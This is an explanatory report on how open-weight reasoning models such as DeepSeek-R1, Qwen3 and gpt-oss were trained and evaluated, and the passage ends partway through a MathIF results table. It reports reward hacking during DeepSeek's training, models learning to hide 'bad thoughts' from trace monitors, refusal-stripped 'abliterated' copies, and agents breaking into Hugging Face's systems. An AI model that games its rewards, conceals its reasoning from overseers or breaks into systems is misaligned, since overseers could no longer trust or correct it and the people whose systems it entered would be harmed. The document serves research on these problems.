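# Safety and behaviour evaluations of open-weight reasoning models such as gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1

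## What open-weight reasoning models are and why they are tested as a group

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this type of model widely known in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss followed later that year. Outside researchers have since tested all three families on instruction following, honesty, factual reliability, refusals and behaviour as agents (programs that use tools to carry out tasks), and some of these tests can't be run on a closed model.

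Suppose a user asks how much two adults and one child pay in total at a museum where adults pay 12 euros and children pay half. A reasoning model might first write: "Two adults, 24. A child pays half of 12, so 6. Total 30. Wait, is there a family discount? The question mentions none. 30." It then writes, "The total is 30 euros." The first passage is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, and the second is the main response. Special markers in the output separate the two, so a program can split them and score each on its own.

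The "wait" in the example is typical. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report that such words often mark the places where R1 goes back over what it has already written. An ordinary language model can also show its working, but it usually follows one line of reasoning and rarely goes back to try another. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's traces "thoughts" but say they do not assume any likeness to human ones. Researchers have to test whether a trace shows what actually influenced the answer, a property known as faithfulness.

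A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what it writes. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, usually on the hosting site Hugging Face, so anybody with enough hardware can run the model, inspect it or train it further. When a company keeps the weights private, people can use the model only through the company's website or programming interface. Developers who publish weights seldom release the training data as well. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training procedure but withheld the data, which is one reason to avoid the looser term "open-source". Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who uses these models, also consider "open-weight" more precise, since it covers any downloadable weights whatever the licence.

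### The families and their successors

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also published smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1, a method called distillation. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated version of R1 called R1-0528.

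Qwen3, released in April 2025, has main models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the complete family. Qwen3 also introduced thinking mode, a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off in the same weights, which is convenient for experiments. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss used different training recipes, and these differences affect the evaluation results.

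None of these models is still state of the art. DeepSeek has since moved through V3.1 and V3.2 to V4 and V4.1. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and had presented Qwen3.8 by August. The main rivals, also Chinese, are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, and Z.ai's GLM series, with GLM-5.2 dating from June and GLM-5.3 from August. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The gap with the leading closed models has also narrowed, at least in computer security, where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months in July 2026.

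### What published weights allow an evaluator to do

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how capable a reasoning model could be, but OpenAI released neither its traces nor its training recipe. Marjanović and colleagues describe R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model to give access to its traces, and they based a large study on that access alone. They note that Google's Gemini 2.5 also made its reasoning accessible while its weights stayed private. But a provider can stop showing traces or replace them with summaries at any time, whereas anyone who runs the weights sees every token. Tests that score the trace need its full text, and ReasonIF, which measures whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, leaves out closed models.

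The second advantage is that downloaded weights do not change. A company can update a closed model without changing its name, or retire it, and then nobody can check earlier results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists a dependable base that providers cannot change or deprecate as one benefit of open weights. Fixed weights do not guarantee identical results, though, because text generation is partly random and a hosting company may serve a compressed copy that behaves a little differently. A careful replication therefore also has to match the settings and the numerical format.

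Fixed weights also allow controlled comparisons. With Qwen3, a researcher can put the same question to the same weights with thinking mode on and off, and attribute the difference to the reasoning trace, or at least to the switch. The nearest equivalent for R1 is a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, which Marjanović and colleagues found less likely to give harmful answers. This is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in their later training, including safety training. Evaluators also cannot rely on newer models having a switch. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 always reasons and that Z.ai no longer supports turning this off.

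Researchers can also retrain the weights to repair a fault or to measure how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. Customers of a closed model can retrain it only as far as the provider allows. AISI says that some kinds of safety research, including its own, require access to the weights.

Hardware limits who can run the largest models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum for that model, far beyond a home computer. A university group that wants to study models of this size must rent machines, use a hosting company's copy or settle for a different, smaller model from the same family.

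### How many people use them

A flaw in one of these models matters more if thousands of other products inherit it. Lambert and Brand collected download counts from Hugging Face, with a snapshot on 23 May 2026:

| Model | First released | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 24.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 32 billion | 24.7 million |
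| Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 0.6 billion | 108 million |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 8 billion | 63 million |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 32 billion | 34.1 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 4.4 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about 20 billion | 68.3 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 120 billion | 37.8 million |

A download here means any request to the server for the model's files. Automated test pipelines and bots make such requests all day, mostly for small models, which probably explains a good part of the 108 million downloads of the smallest Qwen3. Download counts also understate large deployments, because a company that fetches gpt-oss-120b once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download. DeepSeek's share of use looks different when measured by traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. In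 June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the open-model text that Lambert and Brand could track there.

Counts of derivatives, the modified models that other people train from a published one, are better evidence of inheritance. Qwen models were the starting point for 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face had counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives by August, about half of the 300,000 that Alibaba claims. Constellation Research quotes the same Hugging Face report as finding 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of the year. The lower total is preferable, and it is still too large for anyone to evaluate each derivative separately, so tests of the parent model are often the only ones available.

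Capable models are not always widely used. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. In its first month, people downloaded it a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1 in the month after R1's release, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss over the same period after its release.

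### Releases that nobody can recall

Developers protect a model with both model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, so that the model declines, for example, to help with a weapon. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitors and account bans that a provider runs around the model, and they are lost when somebody else hosts the weights, unless the new host builds its own. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible by a person who has them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual name for copies whose refusals someone has removed. People can therefore download such a copy instead of making one, but many of the listings may be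 variants of the same few models, and the count doesn't measure how many people use them.

A developer who finds a dangerous fault after release can publish a corrected version, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The developer's best chance to act is therefore before release. When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights because the model was better at finding and exploiting security flaws than the company had expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned two weeks of testing and strengthening, during which only selected security partners would have access, and that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards.

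Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which requires certain large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it. Such a licence restrains businesses that can be sued, but does little to stop an attacker with a private copy. Independent tests are needed to show how much the two weeks of hardening achieved.

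### The argument over openness

The question had become openly political a month earlier, when Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models and reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of firms responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day. There were more than 70 within days and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

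Much of the signatories' case is economic. They argue that open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own model, paying top prices or being locked in to one supplier, and that competition spreads the gains. On safety, they write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open ones let a broad community examine behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control a model once it is released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong remedy.

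Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His disagreement is narrower than the press coverage suggested. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

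Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that open models make more valuable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on closed American models had blocked the work. Open weights helped a defender there, but this is a single case in computer security, where a defender can often patch a flaw within days, so it is weak evidence about biology. The signatories' claim that outsiders find faults in open models is easier to check, because the outsiders have published their findings.

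### A class by release, not by behaviour

Open-weight models are models whose developers have released the weights. This makes it reasonable to study them with the same methods, but it is little reason to expect the same results. In a preliminary comparison on mathematics problems, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much as DeepSeek-R1 does, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. Even one model's behaviour can vary with the language of the question. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government positions far more often in Chinese than in English. General claims about open-weight models therefore need to specify which models they are based on.

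Results also need dates, because each one belongs to the checkpoint (the saved version of a model's weights) that produced it. The original R1 solved 25.4% of the software tasks in one of CAISI's tests, and the May 2025 update, still called R1, solved 44.6%. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning real vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months. These are gains in capability. Refusals or honesty might change less, or in the other direction, and only rerunning the tests would show which.

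Old results still have some practical value because old checkpoints stay in use. By May 2026 the original R1 had 24.8 million downloads and its update had 8.8 million, though part of the gap is due to the original's four-month head start. Anyone who built a product on the original and never replaced it is still running the model that the early evaluations tested.

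## How DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss were trained, and how closed models differ

Developers build a reasoning model in two phases. During pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI all used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, but they treated the reasoning trace differently, and some disclosed much more about their methods than others.

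### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek's account is the most detailed of the three. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) begin with an experimental model, R1-Zero. They trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

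The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases. To score format, it checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The usual alternative to checkable rewards is a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an output is. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a model learns to exploit their flaws during long training, which is known as reward hacking. But checkable rewards limit which questions can be used. DeepSeek's set for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness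 is hard to determine. The checks are also shallow, since a blind guess on a question with four options receives the full accuracy reward a quarter of the time.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes to the weights is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of outputs, 16 in DeepSeek's training, and a program scores every one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output, which expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

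Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of all rewards in the group.

In the earlier museum question, two adults pay 12 euros each and a child pays half. The model might write four outputs. The first adds 24 and 6 and answers 30. The second charges the child full price and answers 36. The third leaves out the child and answers 24. The fourth uses an unsupported price of about 10 euros per person and answers 30. The accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four outputs use the tags correctly, the format reward adds the same amount to each output's reward and the advantages stay the same.

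Training then makes the first and fourth outputs more likely and the other two less likely. Let ρᵢ be the probability of output i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

The clip function keeps ρᵢ within two limits, so training stops rewarding further increases once a good output has become 1 + ε times as likely. Dᵢ estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the cap applied only once an output had become 11 times as likely. It set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. These settings let the model move far from its original style of writing.

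Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the four answers is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, no answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing about accuracy from the group. The useful questions are therefore those the model gets right only some of the time.

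Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, needs another large network to predict the final reward from a partial output. Guo and colleagues consider this prediction especially hard for reasoning models, which often revise what they wrote earlier. In their comparison on mathematics problems, the older algorithm did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual setting but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources.

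The advantage is one number for the whole output, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from traces. The fourth answer in the example gets the same reinforcement as the first, although its reasoning is worthless. The reward does not measure whether the steps support the answer, whether the trace mentions everything that influenced the answer or whether a person could follow the trace. Training still favours good reasoning on average, because good reasoning leads to correct answers more often, but a trace that helps the model reach an answer can still explain that answer poorly.

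The method raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it further, to 86.7%. The outputs also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning behaviour that emerged without anyone teaching it.

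DeepSeek's own paper gives reasons to qualify that claim. The base model's training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI models, and a large amount of mathematical and programming text with worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen patterns that the base model had already seen. The use of "wait" also rose sharply after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length around step 8,200. The longer limit may explain part of the change.

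### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing came from the base model's training text, which is mostly in those two languages, and the reward did not discourage it. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows the model's scores after each stage on AIME 2024 and on IF-Eval, which tests whether answers follow format instructions.

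| Model or stage | Training | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of rewritten traces | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, stage 4 (final) | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 83.3 | 79.8 |

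Almost all of DeepSeek-R1's improvement in instruction following came from the two rounds of fine-tuning and the final stage, which included general instructions. The second stage, which rewarded reasoning, raised the model's AIME score by 15 points but its score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, by only 0.3.

The first stage gave R1's traces their conversational style. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero traces that had led to correct answers, and annotators rewrote some of them to sound more natural. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 therefore tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero preferred "we" or no pronoun. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. They also warn that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid style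 reflects DeepSeek's engineering, not human-like intelligence. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" in R1's output are therefore partly the result of product design.

In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It equals the number of words in the target language divided by all words in the trace, so a trace with 180 English words out of 200 scores 0.9 on an English question. DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller model with and without it. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas they became steadily more mixed without it. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted to make the traces readable.

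The third stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples with the second-stage model, kept only correct answers and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Accounts differ on which model DeepSeek then fine-tuned on this data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says it was the second-stage model, but Guo and colleagues, who developed R1, list the original base model. If the developers' account is right, the final R1 learned from the earlier reinforcement learning only through written examples, which DeepSeek had selected partly for their style.

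The last stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety, since a program cannot check either. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It applied the helpfulness reward only to the main response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the safety reward to the reasoning trace as well. It used general instructions and these reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

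DeepSeek therefore did train R1's traces directly, through their language, tone and safety. It did not reward them for faithfulness.

DeepSeek trained its six distilled models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. These models did not go through R1's final stage, which used a safety reward, so the full R1's safety results may not apply to them.

### How Qwen3 combined two modes

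Alibaba followed a similar sequence for its largest models. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it pre-trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. In post-training, Alibaba first fine-tuned the models on long reasoning traces, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. Third, it fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces, and fourth, it applied reinforcement learning on a wide range of general tasks. The report's overview lists no separate safety stage, but Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text for safety and other properties to help it filter and mix the data.

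The third stage, which Alibaba calls thinking mode fusion, lets users switch the trace on and off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a user turns thinking off, the software that formats the conversation inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn. The network itself is unchanged, but it has learned to answer directly after such a block.

Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes use the same weights, but Alibaba trained each mode on different examples, which complicates experiments that compare them. If the model follows instructions better with thinking off, the reason may be the absence of a reasoning trace, or the examples without traces may have taught the model to answer more obediently.

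Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B went through the fusion stage. The smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B learned both modes by distillation from these two. They first learned to imitate text written by a larger model. Then, in on-policy distillation, they generated text themselves and learned from the probabilities that the larger model assigned to each possible next token. The Qwen Team found that distillation gave small models better performance than reinforcement learning and used less compute. Evaluations of Qwen3-8B, a popular choice because it runs on modest hardware, therefore test a distilled model.

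Putting both modes in one model is difficult. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on another two-mode model, reports that results depend heavily on the proportion of training examples with and without reasoning traces, and that a poor balance can make the modes harder to control. In July 2025, three months after the first release of Qwen3, Alibaba stopped combining the modes and published separate thinking and non-thinking updates, which it said gave better quality. The two updates have different weights, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

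### gpt-oss, an open release with closed-model training

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that gpt-oss was trained with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models. The training problems came from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. The card describes this training in a few sentences and omits the algorithm, the reward formula and the number of problems. OpenAI has not published o3's full recipe either, so outsiders cannot check how similar the two methods are.

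The card describes safety in more detail. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the pre-training data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decline requests for it. Removing the refusals from gpt-oss does not restore the missing knowledge, although a determined attacker could add some of it by further training.

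During post-training, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). OpenAI had introduced the method for its closed models in December 2024. In ordinary refusal training, a model sees examples of good and bad answers and has to infer the rule behind them. Deliberative alignment teaches the rule itself, in two steps:

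1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies and writes an answer. A second model selects the good examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the trace and the answer, so that the model learns to recall the policy when it needs it.
2. The developer applies reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that can see the policy scores the final answers.

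If a user asks for help forging a prescription, a model trained this way might write in its trace that the request concerns fraud and that the policy allows general information but not instructions, and then decline. Developers hope that a model that has learned the policy will also apply it to cases the training examples didn't cover.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the system message takes priority over the developer's message, which takes priority over the user's. Text returned by a tool ranks lowest, which matters for agents that read web pages and emails written by strangers.

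Unusually, OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of either gpt-oss model, according to its model card. It made this choice because its earlier research found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. A monitor that reads the traces has a better chance of catching misconduct if they haven't been trained to look good. However, the traces may contain false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's policies, so the company advises developers to filter or summarise them before showing them to users.

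Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek applied its safety reward to the model's traces, so a harmless-looking trace from R1 is weaker evidence of harmless reasoning than one from gpt-oss. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, and pressure on the answer can also change the trace. Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first described it, also includes fine-tuning on traces, and OpenAI does not explain in the card how that fits with its statement about the traces. It may have meant only that it did not score them during reinforcement learning.

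A developer can choose how to train a model separately from how to release it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI says gpt-oss has a similar personality to the models in ChatGPT because their training was similar. In some respects, researchers may therefore learn more from gpt-oss about OpenAI's closed models than about R1 or Qwen3.

### What closed developers add and what they hide

OpenAI warns that companies using gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the system-level protections in OpenAI's own products. At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without the filter that the company runs on its official service, which gives some idea of how much such protections contribute. The filter checks the user's message for risky keywords. If it finds any, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety standards, and the system can withdraw the answer.

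For this test, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o judged the answers. R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, and the filter reduced this to 8.5%. Outright refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, so much of the reduction came from blocking answers. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.0% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.7%, but those results include whatever filters their providers run, so they are best compared with R1 plus its filter. Someone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter, which has the 25.2% rate. Because DeepSeek designed the test, the difference between R1 with and without the filter is more trustworthy than the ranking against competitors.

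Another of DeepSeek's tests shows why a provider might not want users to see traces. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety when the judge saw both the trace and the answer, and 58.0 when DeepSeek hid the trace. Some traces evidently contained unsafe material that the answers left out, even though R1's training included a safety reward for traces. DeepSeek says many of the failures on this benchmark involved copyright, such as reproducing song lyrics, so the low scores do not mainly reflect help with violence or weapons.

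In September 2024, OpenAI gave three reasons for showing users only summaries of o1's traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor traces that it had not trained to please users. It later gave a reason similar to the last one for not directly training gpt-oss's traces. A company that shows users raw traces is under pressure to make them presentable, and training them for that purpose could make them less useful for monitoring. But if the company hides the traces, nobody else can monitor them.

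The competitive reason has become more prominent since then. A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the outputs, and full traces are especially valuable because they contain the worked reasoning. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all accused Chinese companies of such distillation. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* adds that Google counted over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against Gemini, and that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of using disguised methods to copy American models. These figures come from the companies that say they were targeted, and Anthropic's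 count depends on its own judgement of which interactions were distillation.

The companies also make a safety argument. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, since training on a model's outputs does not copy the filters around it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects that distillation is standard industry practice. It points out that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and that when a lawyer asked Elon Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied that AI companies generally do such things. Its author works on the Olmo models, which also use distillation. The objection weakens the charge that Chinese firms did something exceptional,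 but it does not address the loss of safeguards.

A provider can also interfere with distillation while still showing traces. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing tokens that makes traces poor training data. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, models trained on the altered traces did much worse than those trained on ordinary ones, while the original model stayed just as accurate. If a closed provider adopted this method, outside researchers would be studying traces that the provider had deliberately altered. Researchers who download a model's weights control how it chooses tokens.

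Most differences between how closed and open-weight models are trained remain unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety policies, test results and general descriptions of their methods, but not the training data, full reward design or complete set of filters for their leading models. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a closed developer rewards its model for reasoning in one language, as DeepSeek does, or what share of refusals comes from the model rather than a filter. Open-weight developers also withhold a lot. DeepSeek describes its rewards but not its full training data, and OpenAI describes neither for gpt-oss.

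### What changed in 2026

DeepSeek has since replaced an important part of its recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer ends with a single round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. It first trains more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and coding, with fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combines them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own outputs, and training minimises

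L = Σ wᵢ D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of specialist i. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. Imagine that only two tokens are possible, that the student gives each a probability of 50% and that the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

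This changes how the final model learns to write its reasoning trace. GRPO gives the whole output one score, but distillation gives the student a target for every token, including those in the trace. V4 therefore learns to imitate the specialists' traces in detail. That should make its traces more consistent in style, but it does not make them more faithful. The specialists still learned with GRPO, so they could have a habit of leaving out the real reason for an answer and pass it on to V4.

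DeepSeek also changed how it scores tasks that a program cannot check. For V4, it dropped conventional reward models and had the model judge outputs against written criteria, using reinforcement learning to improve its judgements. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this gives robust scores with little human labelling. Guo and colleagues had warned that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and a model that grades its own kind of work may miss the same errors it makes. Outside tests would be needed to show whether the written criteria prevent these problems.

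V4 has three reasoning modes, one without a trace and two with traces of different lengths. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each mode with different length penalties, so trace length is now a direct target of training. In the highest mode, the model receives an added instruction to write out every intermediate step and every rejected hypothesis. Traces in this mode are long partly because of that instruction, so length alone is little evidence of whether a trace is complete.

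The treatment of old traces has also changed. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to delete the traces from earlier turns, and DeepSeek's V3.2 discarded them whenever the user sent a new message. V4 keeps all of them in conversations that involve tools, so that the model does not have to repeat its earlier reasoning. An error in an early trace can therefore affect what the model does many steps later.

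Qwen has returned to combined models, which can answer with or without reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested two of them, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in both modes. Researchers can therefore run the same kind of comparison on newer weights, though each mode may have had its own training examples.

Other developers now offer several levels of effort instead of a simple switch, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, whose users choose low, medium or high reasoning in the system message. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length rise steadily with the effort setting on reasoning tests and agent tasks. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint can therefore disagree only because one used a higher setting, and a published score is hard to interpret if the setting is not reported.

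## Whether reasoning weakens instruction following: MathIF and Qwen3

Users of language models often specify the form of an answer as well as its content. A teacher may want at most 100 words, a program may need a reply without commas, and a company may forbid its chatbot to reveal a password. In 2025 several research groups reported that reasoning models often fail to follow such instructions, and some groups attributed the failures to the reasoning. Their tests concern instructions about the main response; instructions about the reasoning trace are a separate problem, which *ReasonIF* (2025) covers.

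### Mathematics problems with extra instructions

The best-known of these tests is MathIF, which Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It has 420 mathematics problems with added constraints on how to write the answer. The problems range from primary-school word problems from the GSM8K collection to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. A third of the prompts contain one constraint, a third two and a third three. The 15 constraints include a word limit, a required language, using only lowercase letters and ending with a fixed phrase, and a short program can check each of them.

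Suppose the museum question from earlier came with two constraints: use no commas, and finish with "Any other questions?" A model replies, "Two adults pay 24 euros, the child pays 6 and the total is 30. Any other questions?" The total and the ending are right, but there is a comma. MathIF gives each reply two scores for instruction following. If Iᵢ is 1 when the reply satisfies constraint i and 0 when it doesn't, then for n constraints

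strict score = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ

per-constraint score = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

This reply gets a strict score of 0 and a per-constraint score of 0.5. MathIF scores the mathematics separately, so the reply still counts as a correct solution.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models. The table shows nine of them, with all scores in per cent.

| Model | Strict score | Per-constraint score | Problems solved, no constraints | Problems solved, with constraints |
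|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 60.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 57.3 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
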